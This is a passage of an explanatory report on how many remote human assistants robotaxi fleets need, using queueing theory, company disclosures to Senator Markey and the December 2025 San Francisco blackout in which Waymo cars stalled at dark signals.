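But the effective ratio does not show that Waymo in 2026 needed far fewer people than Cruise in 2023. Cruise's ratio of one person to 15 or 20 cars counted cars on the road, so it should be compared with Waymo's 17 to 23, and the two ranges overlap. Waymo's figure of 43 makes it look more than twice as efficient as Cruise, but most of that gap comes from counting parked cars. Waymo may still need much less help per mile, since a company can have more people on duty than its requests require.

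The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. A company might report that each engineer supervises 40 agents when only 15 are running at a typical moment.

### Waymo's fleet since February

Waymo has grown since then. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) put the fleet at nearly 3,800 vehicles in the spring. FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* (2026), a forecast compiled from news reports and filings, gives 3,871 in June and 4,488 in November, when weekly driverless miles reached 6 million. The February staffing figure still appears to be the latest available, so the last two columns below show the ratios if Waymo still had 70 people on duty.

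| 2026 | Vehicles | Miles per week | Nominal ratio with 70 on duty | Effective ratio with 70 on duty, at 15 to 20 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 | 4 million | 43 | 17 to 23 |
| June | 3,871 | 3.9 million | 55 | 17 to 22 |
| November | 4,488 | 6 million | 64 | 26 to 34 |

Between February and June the fleet grew by 29 percent while its weekly mileage hardly changed. With constant staffing, the nominal ratio would have risen from 43 to 55, although the same number of people would have been covering almost the same amount of driving. A company can therefore improve its nominal ratio by adding cars, even if the fleet drives no more than before.

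Waymo's cars were also driving more miles by November, so it would have needed about 105 people on duty to stay at February's 340 miles per assistant-hour. If it had fewer, each assistant was covering more driving. Waymo suspended freeway rides in mid-November, which probably lowered its average speed and kept more cars on the road for every mile driven, so the November row may understate the effective ratio.

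### Ratios in China

Chinese regulators set the ratio themselves. According to Human Progress, they long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles on the road, and have since loosened the rule. This account is secondhand and doesn't give the current requirement.

A ratio of one operator for every three cars is far stricter than necessary if operators only give advice. Under that rule, each of Cruise's assistants would have been busy only 6 to 12 percent of the time. The rule makes more sense if operators watch the cars continuously, as the title "safety operator" suggests. Human Progress also says that regulators were worried about taxi drivers losing their jobs. If the ratio was set partly to protect those jobs, it is poor evidence of how much help the cars need.

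Companies have a strong financial reason to want a looser rule. The Chinese company Pony.ai plans to have more than 3,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026, according to Longport. If 3,000 were on the road at once, a ratio of one person to three vehicles would require 1,000 people on duty.

Wang Haojun of Pony.ai told Longport that miles per intervention mean little once a car has no driver to intervene, and that the measures to watch are the size of the operation and the remote assistance ratio. Wang is right about miles per intervention, but a company can raise the remote assistance ratio, like the older measure, without improving its cars. Buying more cars raises the nominal ratio, and sending assistants home raises the effective ratio too, though it makes answers slower.

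### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

None of the seven companies told Senator Markey how often their cars request assistance or what proportion of sessions changed a car's driving plan. After his office followed up, four supplied further figures on network delay but none on how often cars request assistance.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports as its first finding that every company "refused to disclose" the frequency. "Refused" describes some of the companies' replies more accurately than others.

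| Company | What its letter said about frequency |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Frequency "varies"; offered a briefing that would protect proprietary information |
| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, and the lack of a standard measure would make it misleading; also confidential |
| Motional | Described how the types of request had changed, but gave no rate and no reason for leaving it out |
| Nuro | Specific details could harm security or privacy, or reveal proprietary information |
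| Tesla | Skipped the question and cited trade secrets for what it had left out |
| Waymo | A trade secret, and "not material" to understanding how well the system performs |
| Zoox | Did not address the question |

May Mobility's objection about standards is partly valid. One company may count every question its cars send, another only those that a person answers, and a third only those that hold up a car. California's disengagement reports had the same kind of problem. But a company can publish its definition with its number, and even if outsiders couldn't compare that number across companies, they could use it to see whether that company's cars were improving.

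The trade secret argument is harder to dismiss. Waymo said in its letter that the data would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. This may well be true, since a rival could estimate Waymo's labor costs from its request rate. But the claim is in tension with Waymo's other argument, that the raw number of requests reveals little about how well the system performs. Waymo could reply that competitors, unlike the public, know how to interpret the number. Publishing the share of requests for which a car had to wait for a response would help the public interpret it.

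The Waymo letter that gave the figures of 70 assistants and 3,000 vehicles also listed "operator-to-vehicle ratios" as confidential. Waymo presumably meant more detailed ratios, such as those for a single city at a busy hour, which would be much more informative than the overall ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant.

Cruise disclosed its session rate only under pressure from a critical news report, after it had taken its driverless cars off the road. By then it had little competitive position left to protect.

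Markey's report concluded from the companies' silence that if people help often, the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention". The number of requests alone doesn't show that, because a cautious car may ask for confirmation of things it would have handled correctly, as Waymo says its cars do. A company with a careful system could therefore look worse if it published a high rate. The rates would still be worth disclosing even if they weren't alarming. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) was more measured than the report, writing that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard.

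### Two claims Waymo made without figures

Waymo wrote in its letter that requests grow more slowly than miles driven, because improvements to the system have "materially reduced" the rate per mile. It also wrote that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.

The staffing figure is compatible with the first claim but can't confirm it. Suppose Waymo's cars asked for help as often as Cruise's did, about every 4.5 miles. Each assistant would then receive about 76 requests an hour, or one every 48 seconds. If a request took 20 seconds of human time on average, the assistant would be busy for 25 minutes of each hour, which is manageable. Now suppose the cars asked only every 50 miles. Each assistant would receive about seven requests an hour and have plenty of spare time, but Waymo might still keep 70 people on duty in case of an evening with unusually many requests.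 The published figures are consistent with both request rates, which differ by a factor of eleven.

A second staffing figure would help, but it would not by itself show whether the cars needed help less often. If Waymo announced that it had 80 people on duty for 6 million miles a week, the number of assistants per mile would have fallen by about a quarter. Fewer requests per mile could explain the drop, but so could the greater efficiency of a larger pool of assistants. Vogt expected Cruise to need fewer assistants per car as its fleet grew, because bursts of requests in one place matter less when many people share the work. Queueing formulas can estimate the size of this effect, but they require the request rate.

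The first claim could also be true if the improvement were small. If miles doubled and requests rose by 90 percent, requests would have grown more slowly than miles, but Waymo would need nearly twice as much human time. "Materially reduced" suggests a larger improvement, and Waymo could state its size, since it says it records requests by city, time of day and mileage.

The second claim fits what Vogt said about Cruise, that many sessions ended before anyone looked. It is believable, because when a car asks for help early, the obstacle will often move before a person can reply. But we can infer little about human time from it, because the requests that resolve themselves also take the least work. If 80 of 100 requests resolve themselves after an assistant has spent 2 seconds on each, and the other 20 need a minute each, the 80 use 160 seconds of human time and the 20 use 1,200. The "vast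 majority" of requests would then account for about 12 percent of the work.

Both claims could also be true while the average request becomes harder. The mix of requests changes, as it did at Motional, and if the remaining requests take longer to answer, human time falls more slowly than the number of requests.

### The number that would settle it

The most useful single number would be the minutes that remote assistants spend on requests for each hour the company's vehicles drive. This would include all the time from when an assistant opens a request until they are free to take another.

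This number avoids most of the problems with the other measures. Parked cars and assistants waiting for work don't affect it. A request that resolves itself before anyone opens it adds nothing, so cautious cars would not make a company look worse. Cruise's figure of 2 to 4 percent of driving time, or 1.2 to 2.4 minutes per hour, comes close, but it may include time when no person was looking.

It would also give the offered load, the average number of people busy at once. With 1,190 to 1,590 Waymo cars on the road, 0.6 minutes of assistance per driving hour would keep 12 to 16 people busy on average, and 2.4 minutes would keep 48 to 63 busy. The published figures fit both rates, so they don't show whether Waymo's 70 assistants would have a large reserve for emergencies or very little.

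Companies probably have the data already. Waymo logs every interaction and measures how long its assistants take. Motional tracks the time needed to connect and resolve a request. Zoox monitors its tacticians' workload in real time and will make fewer robotaxis available if that workload gets too high.

However, publishing the number could lead companies to lower it by pressing their assistants to answer faster, and some assistants would then approve plans they hadn't properly looked at. Waymo says it grades its assistants on correctness as well as speed, and a public measure would need a similar check. The number also leaves out how long cars waited and the work of police and firefighters who deal with cars stuck in the street.

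### What happened to the promised legislation

When Markey released the findings on March 31, 2026, he said he would "soon" introduce a bill. It would set standards for where remote assistants work, what qualifications they need and how long the network delay may be, and it would include "robust reporting requirements" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He did not say in the release whether companies would have to report how often assistants help.

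There is no sign that Markey has introduced it. A later statement from his office, republished by Capitol Releases (2026), mentions the March report and lists his other vehicle bills, none of which is about remote assistance. He introduced one of them, the AV Safety Data Act, in the Senate on January 29, 2026, before the findings came out. It would make NHTSA collect data on miles traveled, injuries and unplanned stoppages, according to his office's announcement (2026). Like California's immobilization reports, it would not count requests for remote assistance.

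The House of Representatives has made progress on one of Markey's concerns, remote staff working overseas, but only for trucks and other commercial motor vehicles. On May 22, 2026, the transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transportation bill that contains the first federal framework for driverless trucks operating between states. The bill would require remote assistants and remote drivers to be in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). This would not affect Aurora, whose assistants for its driverless trucks already work in Texas and Pennsylvania. It also would not cover Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, because they help robotaxis. In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thought it uncertain whether Congress would agree on wider rules for autonomous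 vehicles.

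## Calculating how many supervisors a growing fleet needs

A company that puts ten times as many cars on the road needs fewer than ten times as many remote assistants, because a larger group shares uneven work more efficiently. This saving is large when a fleet is small and shrinks to almost nothing as it grows. The company can calculate the saving with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, if it knows how often cars request help and how long each request takes.

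No company publishes both how often its cars ask for help and how long each request takes, so the calculation needs assumptions. Suppose each car on the road asks for help three times an hour, and each request takes a person 36 seconds. Each car then needs 108 seconds of help an hour, or 3 percent of its driving time, which is the middle of the range Cruise gave in 2023.

### How many vehicles one person can run

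Roboticists first studied the problem for a single operator. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined fan-out as the number of robots one person can effectively operate at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again.

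fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A car in the example drives itself for 1,164 seconds and then needs 36 seconds of an assistant's time. Its fan-out is 1,200 / 36, or about 33. This is an upper limit, because an assistant with 33 cars would have no breaks, and the cars would have to need help one after another, without overlapping.

Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that a designer can raise neglect time by slowing the robot down, because the robot then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Fan-out goes up even though the robot gets less done. They also warned that interaction takes more effort as fan-out rises, partly because the operator has to remember the state of more robots.

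The formula leaves out the time a vehicle spends waiting for the operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle waits while the operator is busy with another one and the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help.

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

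If each car in the example waited 12 seconds for attention, fan-out would fall from 33 to 25.

Cummings and Mitchell tested this on 12 people, who each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Drones waited 264 seconds on average when the operator didn't realize they needed attention, compared with 35 seconds when they were in a queue. Including these waits in the calculation reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was smallest with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough.

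The long unnoticed waits are probably less of a problem with robotaxis. If the car sends a request, it appears on an assistant's screen, where it is harder to miss than a drone circling in the wrong place.

Fan-out is much lower when people have to watch vehicles continuously. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports an experiment in which 24 people monitored three to nine simulated cars and decided when to hand one over to a separate remote operator. They did best with five to seven cars. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for needless interventions. According to the paper's abstract, they could temporarily handle nine without a significant drop in performance. Coventry University's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), says performance "dropped considerably" at nine, but the abstract is a better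 guide than a press release.

One person can cover even fewer vehicles when driving them remotely. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated remotely driven trucks and found that 0.6 operators per truck worked well, with losses rising steeply below that. Each operator can cover more than one truck only because trucks stand idle between trips. One person can therefore supervise 20 or 30 cars only if the cars drive themselves and can detect when they need help.

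### Sharing one queue

At companies such as Waymo, assistants share one queue of requests. The offered load is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours of human time each one takes. If 100 cars make 300 requests an hour and each takes 36 seconds, or 0.01 hours, the offered load is 3, which means that three assistants are busy on average.

Three people on duty would not be enough, because requests don't arrive evenly. Sometimes none come in for a minute, and sometimes six arrive together. Three people couldn't make up the time lost during lulls, so the queue would keep growing. The company needs some spare staff and has to work out how many.

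The standard tool is the Erlang C formula, which the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published in 1917 to help telephone exchanges plan their staffing. It gives the probability that a new request finds everyone busy and has to wait. For an offered load a and m people on duty, where m is larger than a, first calculate

W = (a^m / m!) × m / (m − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(m−1)/(m−1)!

The probability of waiting is then W / (S + W). At a load of 3, this probability is 10 percent with six people on duty and 4 percent with seven.

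For planning, a simpler approximation is usually good enough. If there were always enough staff, the number of people busy at any moment would follow a Poisson distribution with mean a, and the standard deviation of that distribution is √a. A company can therefore staff for the average load plus a certain number of standard deviations:

staff = a + b√a

This is the square-root staffing rule. The company chooses b according to how rarely it wants a request to wait. For 1,000 cars and a load of 30, setting b at 1 takes about 36 people, and 21 percent of requests wait. Setting b at 2 takes 41 people and cuts that to 4 percent, and setting it at 3 takes about 47 people and cuts it to 0.3 percent.

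The table uses b = 2. The last column comes from the Erlang C formula, with staff rounded up to whole people.

| Cars driving | Offered load | Staff on duty | Cars per person | Share of time staff are busy | Requests that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 6.5 | 15 | 46 percent | 4 percent |
| 1,000 | 30 | 41 | 24 | 73 percent | 4 percent |
| 10,000 | 300 | 335 | 30 | 90 percent | 3 percent |

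The waits also get shorter, because somebody becomes free sooner when more people are on duty. Among requests that have to wait, the average wait is 9 seconds in the smallest fleet, 3 in the middle one and 1 in the largest.

The benefit comes from sharing the queue, so a company loses it if it divides its staff. Ten cities with 100 cars each and separate teams would need 65 people on duty, while one team for all 1,000 cars would need 41.

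In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) found the same pattern in a more elaborate model. In their system, a car that needs help sends out many simulations of what might happen next, and a different person advises on each one, taking a minute on average. They calculated the staff needed for peak-hour traffic in ten large US metropolitan areas if every vehicle were driverless. Los Angeles has 2.1 times as much traffic as Minneapolis but would need only 1.8 times as many people. But doubling the number of simulations per request doubled the staff needed, because those tasks all arrive together.

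Their absolute numbers are much less useful. Daw and colleagues took their request rates from California's disengagement reports, which put Cruise at one disengagement every 5,205 miles in 2018. The remote assistance sessions that Cruise disclosed in 2023 were about a thousand times as frequent. The staffing figures also look too low to meet the paper's target of a 0.1 percent chance that all staff are busy. For New York, the paper's table gives 27 people for each scenario that a car sends out, while the paper's simpler approximation gives about 34. Staff grow more slowly than traffic under either method.

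### Where the saving runs out

Dividing the staffing rule by the number of cars shows why pooling stops helping. With N cars on the road and b = 2, the staff needed per car is

0.03 + 2√(0.03/N)

The first term is the work itself, which stays the same regardless of fleet size. The second is the reserve for uneven arrivals, which shrinks toward zero as the fleet grows. The ratio can therefore never exceed 1 / 0.03, or about 33 cars per person, the same limit that the fan-out formula gave for one tireless operator.

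Growing the fleet from 10,000 cars to 100,000 would raise the ratio only from 30 cars per supervisor to 32. If the company kept 10,000 cars but halved the help each one needed, to 1.5 percent of driving time, the ratio would rise to 57. Beyond a few thousand cars, then, almost all further reductions in staffing per car have to come from rarer or shorter requests for help.

Reducing the number of requests saves less time if the easy ones disappear first. Suppose half of the requests in the example take 12 seconds and half take 60, so the average is still 36. If better software removes all the short ones, the number of requests halves, but human time falls only from 108 seconds an hour to 90. The ceiling rises from 33 to 40, not to the 67 a planner would expect from the number of requests alone.

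The design of the assistant's screen affects how long a request takes. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), 23 people with no experience of the job guided simulated cars past roadworks, with one to four cars needing help at once. They drew a path with the mouse, placed waypoints, or picked one of up to three paths that the software suggested. Cars waited the least when people picked a suggested path, however many cars needed help. Picking a path also had a lower average workload score than drawing one, at 6.1 out of 20 compared with 9.7.

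That result favors Motional's approach, in which the vehicle proposes a plan. The approach depends on the car suggesting a good path, and the experiment did not test whether people would reject a bad one.

Another approach is to help the assistant understand the scene sooner. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes software that scores how urgently each vehicle needs attention and gives the assistant a summary of the surroundings, the vehicle's planned maneuver and why it may need help. If the summary saved 10 of the 36 seconds in the example, the ceiling would rise from 33 cars per person to 46.

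### How busy people can be

The staffing rule assumes that supervisors work equally well however busy they are. In the largest fleet in the table, they are busy 90 percent of the time, and their roughly six free minutes each hour are scattered in gaps of a few seconds. Human factors researchers call this percentage utilization and advise keeping it much lower. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time.

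*Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations* (Cummings, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same upper limit and adds a lower one of 30 percent, below which people become bored and distracted. Both limits are rules of thumb. All the research the paper cites is older than commercial robotaxi services, and the oldest is a 1908 experiment on mice. A robotaxi company could measure its own limits by comparing its assistants' error rates in quiet and busy hours.

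If the limit is about 70 percent, it changes how many supervisors a large fleet needs. A company needs enough supervisors to keep waits short and enough to keep each one below the limit, so it has to use the higher of those two numbers.

| Cars driving | Staff needed to keep waits short (b = 2) | Staff needed to stay at 70 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 43 |
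| 10,000 | 335 | 429 |

Above about 730 cars, the second requirement exceeds the first, and each person can cover at most 23 cars (0.70 / 0.03), however large the fleet grows. Pooling therefore stops helping at a much smaller fleet size than the staffing rule suggests. A company that planned on 335 people for 10,000 cars would be short by more than 90 people.

Exceeding the limit also makes the waits longer than the Erlang C formula predicts. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that lapses in operators' attention kept unmanned vehicles waiting longer when the operators were busier. A simulation that included this link reproduced the experimental results more accurately.

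Staff at an operations center can be near their workload limit before driverless cars add any work. Cummings, Li and colleagues modeled a dispatcher for a regional road network, whose job includes handling roadside incidents and posting messages on overhead signs. They interviewed staff at the North Carolina Turnpike Authority, among others, and simulated 2,000 shifts. The dispatcher was already busy about 76 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that even a little extra work from driverless vehicles would probably require a second person, though this result is specific to that center.

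Very small fleets, by contrast, leave their supervisors idle most of the time. Twenty cars create an offered load of 0.6 and need about two supervisors, who would be busy only 28 percent of the time. A company running a small pilot could give them other duties, but it can't safely cut back to one supervisor.

### When the formula gives the wrong number

The Erlang C formula and the square-root rule assume that cars request help independently of one another. If a single event makes hundreds of cars request help at once, as a power failure did in San Francisco in December 2025, the reserve of b√a is far too small.

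They also assume that any free person can take any request. Waymo certifies its assistants for particular types of question, so some requests can go only to some assistants. If the work splits evenly into k types and each assistant can handle only one, the total becomes a + b√(ka). For 1,000 cars, three separate groups would need 49 people instead of 41, and ten groups would need 65. Certifying people for several types avoids most of this increase but requires more training.

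*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) deliberately separates the fleet manager, who watches many vehicles for anything abnormal, from the remote operator, who handles one vehicle at a time. It cites researchers who argue that one person cannot do both, because understanding a single vehicle's situation takes too much attention. If a company had its fleet managers answer queued requests at busy times, nobody would be watching the rest of the fleet.

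The third assumption, that the average handling time is stable, becomes more dangerous as the fleet grows. Handling times could rise if a software update changes the kinds of requests cars send, the network slows, or staff get tired. Suppose the company has staffed for b = 2 and the average request takes 20 percent longer, about 43 seconds instead of 36.

| Cars driving | Staff on duty | Requests that wait at 36 seconds each | Requests that wait at 43 seconds each |
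|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 4 percent | 9 percent |
| 1,000 | 41 | 4 percent | 32 percent |
| 10,000 | 335 | 3 percent | All of them, and the queue keeps growing |

At 10,000 cars, the offered load has risen from 300 to 360, which is more than 335 people can handle. The large fleet looked efficient because it had proportionally fewer spare people, but that also left it less protected against a wrong estimate. With the 429 people that the 70 percent limit requires, the company would still cope, although its staff would be busy 84 percent of the time. This margin for error is a good reason to keep the limit even if one doubts the research behind it.

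The formula is too pessimistic in one respect. It assumes that every request stays in the queue until someone answers it, but a robotaxi often solves its own problem first and withdraws the request. These withdrawals shorten the queue, and the remaining requests are more likely to be ones a car is waiting on.

### From people on duty to people on the payroll

All these figures are for people on duty at one time, and the payroll has to be several times larger. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars for twelve hours during the day and 300 for twelve hours at night. The offered load at night is 9, which requires 15 people. That is more than a third of the daytime staff for less than a third of the cars, because a smaller team benefits less from pooling.

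Suppose also that a tenth of the work needs a senior team with its own certification, that people spend seven hours of each eight-hour shift at their desks, and that everyone works a 40-hour week. Leave, illness and training take up another 15 percent of paid time. These percentages are invented but typical of shift work.

| What the count includes | People | Cars per person at the busy time |
|---|---|---|
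| Desks at the busy time, with one shared queue | 41 | 24 |
| The same, with a separate senior team | 44 | 23 |
| The same, plus people on breaks | 50 | 20 |
| Everyone needed to cover the whole week | 145 | 7 |
| The same, allowing for leave, illness and training | 171 | 6 |

The senior team adds only three people to the first count, but its members are among the least busy staff. Their load at the busy time is 3, the same as for a fleet of 100 cars, so the team needs six or seven people, who are busy less than half the time. At night the load drops to 0.9 but the team still needs about three people, which brings them close to the 30 percent limit for boredom.

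## Handling many requests at once: the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. That evening so many cars sent requests at once that answers came late, leaving some cars stopped at intersections.

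The square-root staffing rule could not have prevented this, because the requests had a common cause.

### The afternoon and evening by the clock

Most of the detail comes from two filings with the Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on January 30. Three weeks earlier, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, its representative had cited trade secrets in declining to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline. The city replied on February 13 in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments. Waymo argued that the blackout called for no new rules, and the city wanted mandatory emergency plans, but their timelines are mostly consistent.

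| Time | What happened | Account from |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation behind the outage and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic, which firefighters have to move | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
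| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets, and a stopped Waymo car blocks its way | SFMTA |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline and ask it to move that car | SFMTA |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters leave for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells driverless car companies to avoid the area | SFMTA |
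| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking Grant Avenue, and one is still on hold at 5:53 | SFMTA |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again to ask when a field team will reach the ambulance | Waymo and SFMTA |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

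The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked the city's buses or trains, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city thought the true number was much higher because its staff had been too busy to record every incident. It also acknowledged that it could not easily separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the blackout. Calls to 911 were about 40 percent above average that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars.

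The city and Waymo disagree about when the trouble began. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told a hearing in March that problems with the cars started "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo put the start at about 5 pm. Both could be right, since one car in front of a fire engine is a serious problem for the crew but would barely show in fleet-wide statistics.

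It is also unclear who prompted the suspension. Mayor Daniel Lurie had called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to remove the cars immediately, and Lightsource's *wtf happened to waymo during the blackout* raised the possibility that Waymo acted because of that call.

### 1,593 stops, but fewer cars

A total of 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, so at most 829 can have stopped. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops, an average of almost two per vehicle, but Waymo has not published how many different cars stopped. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote after the March hearing that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" had stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentioned more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. Both figures are too high.

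The commission counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo said the count also includes some ordinary delays, such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help. The total therefore overstates the number of long waits for a remote assistant, but it leaves out every wait of under two minutes.

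Most crossings involved no long wait, although videos showed blocked intersections. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's blog post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, they would have delayed less than a quarter of the crossings.

Over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car. This fits the 62 retrievals a Waymo spokesperson reported to KQED and the "at least 63" in SFCTA's account. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

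The most important missing figure is how long the stops lasted. Waymo's cars stood still for a total of about 80 hours if the stops averaged 3 minutes, or about 530 hours if they averaged 20. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. California's new immobilization reports would not fill this gap, because they would have covered only the stops that ended with a retrieval, at most about 60 of the 1,593.

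### A simple model of the backlog

A backlog forms when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose 70 remote assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 300 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 160 a minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for the next car to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 1.1 minutes |
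| 2 | 320 | 2.3 minutes |
| 5 | 800 | 5.7 minutes |

These numbers are only illustrative. Waymo gave the figure of 70 for February 2026, not for the night of the blackout, and has never published the number of requests it received.

The queue also can't keep growing for long as it does in the table, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no further requests. With 829 cars, 300 requests a minute means that each car sends one request for every 2.8 minutes of driving. As more cars stop, fewer requests arrive, until the cars still moving send only the 140 a minute that staff can answer. The queue then stops growing, with about 390 cars driving and 440, more than half the fleet, standing still for a little over 3 minutes each at a time.

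The real surge must have been smaller than this. Even if all 7,000 crossings had taken place between 5 and 6 pm and every one had required a confirmation, there would have been only about 117 requests a minute, which 70 people taking 30 seconds each could have handled. Waymo's staff did fall behind, so at least one of these assumptions must be too generous.

Several explanations are plausible. The same assistants also served Waymo's cars in other cities, so many may already have been busy. Some may not have been certified for this type of question. An assistant may also need longer than 30 seconds to judge a dark intersection full of confused drivers. If only 35 people were free and each took a minute per request, they could answer 35 requests a minute, a quarter of the figure in the first example. The traffic jams may also have generated more requests.

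### Why a bigger fleet has a bigger problem

If 800 cars each have a 1 percent chance of needing help at any given moment, independently of one another, then 8 need help on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and 14 assistants will nearly always be enough. If instead all 800 need help together 1 percent of the time and none do otherwise, the average is still 8, but the standard deviation is about 80. The 14 assistants have nothing to do 99 percent of the time and then face 800 requests at once. A company that planned from its average workload would not notice the difference between the two fleets.

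Growth makes this worse because a larger fleet has fewer spare staff per car. Suppose a blackout leaves a tenth of the fleet needing help at once, and each request takes 36 seconds. With 1,000 cars and 41 staff, 30 of whom are busy with normal work, the other 11 need about five and a half minutes to clear 100 extra requests. With 10,000 cars and 335 staff, 35 spare people need 17 minutes to clear 1,000 requests. AI agents that all rely on the same model or outside service could produce the same kind of surge.

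Sharing staff between cities helps, because a power failure in San Francisco does not affect the cars in Phoenix. Bilal Mahmood, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, objected at the hearing to relying on assistants in the Philippines during a local emergency. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, replied that their location had made no difference. Jain was probably right here, because the network delay from abroad is a fraction of a second and a team based only in San Francisco would have been smaller.

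### How stopped cars produce more requests

So far the model treats each car separately, but a car that waits in a traffic lane can also stop the cars behind it. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some robotaxis in pictures from that night were blocking others. Smith, who writes about the law of automated driving for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggested that staff might have to free certain cars first to clear such a jam.

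The effect on the number of requests can be large. Suppose dark signals cause 100 requests a minute, and each request leads on average to r more, because the waiting car blocks another one that then asks for help. Those requests cause further ones, so the total is

100 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 100 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.1, the total is 111 a minute, which the 70 assistants in the first example can handle. If r is 0.3, the total is 143, which is more than they can answer. Longer waits also raise r, because a car that stands still for ten minutes blocks more traffic than one that pauses for ten seconds. A slight overload can therefore lead to more requests and still longer waits.

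Congestion can also make each request take longer to answer. If an assistant needs 45 seconds instead of 30 because the intersection is full of stopped cars, the same 70 people can answer 93 requests a minute instead of 140. They would fall behind even at the original 100 requests a minute.

This may partly explain why trouble continued after Waymo suspended service at 5:55 pm. The company let passengers finish their trips, and its cars still had to drive through dark, crowded streets to park or reach a depot. Some later reports may also describe cars that had stopped earlier.

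Smith also suspected that the companies' systems for sorting and assigning requests were inadequate, and warned that a poor system could cause "spiraling delays" beyond what a staff shortage would explain. Smith was openly speculating, and wrote most of the post before Waymo gave its account. But the idea fits the rough calculation above, in which the number of crossings alone was not enough to overwhelm 70 people.

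### Whose failure it was

Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the incident was an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems.

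The timeline largely supports this. Waymo waited nearly an hour after requests surged before it suspended service, and by then traffic signals had been dark for almost six hours. An emergency on June 8, 2025 had also been a warning. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, until the mayor texted the company.

Waymo put more weight on the scale of the outage and on an outdated rule in its explanation. It had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response program, told the hearing that the company had not canceled trips immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations safely. Cooper took full responsibility for the poor communication with the city. Waymo also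 pointed out that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, which excuses some of the delay but not the unanswered hotline.

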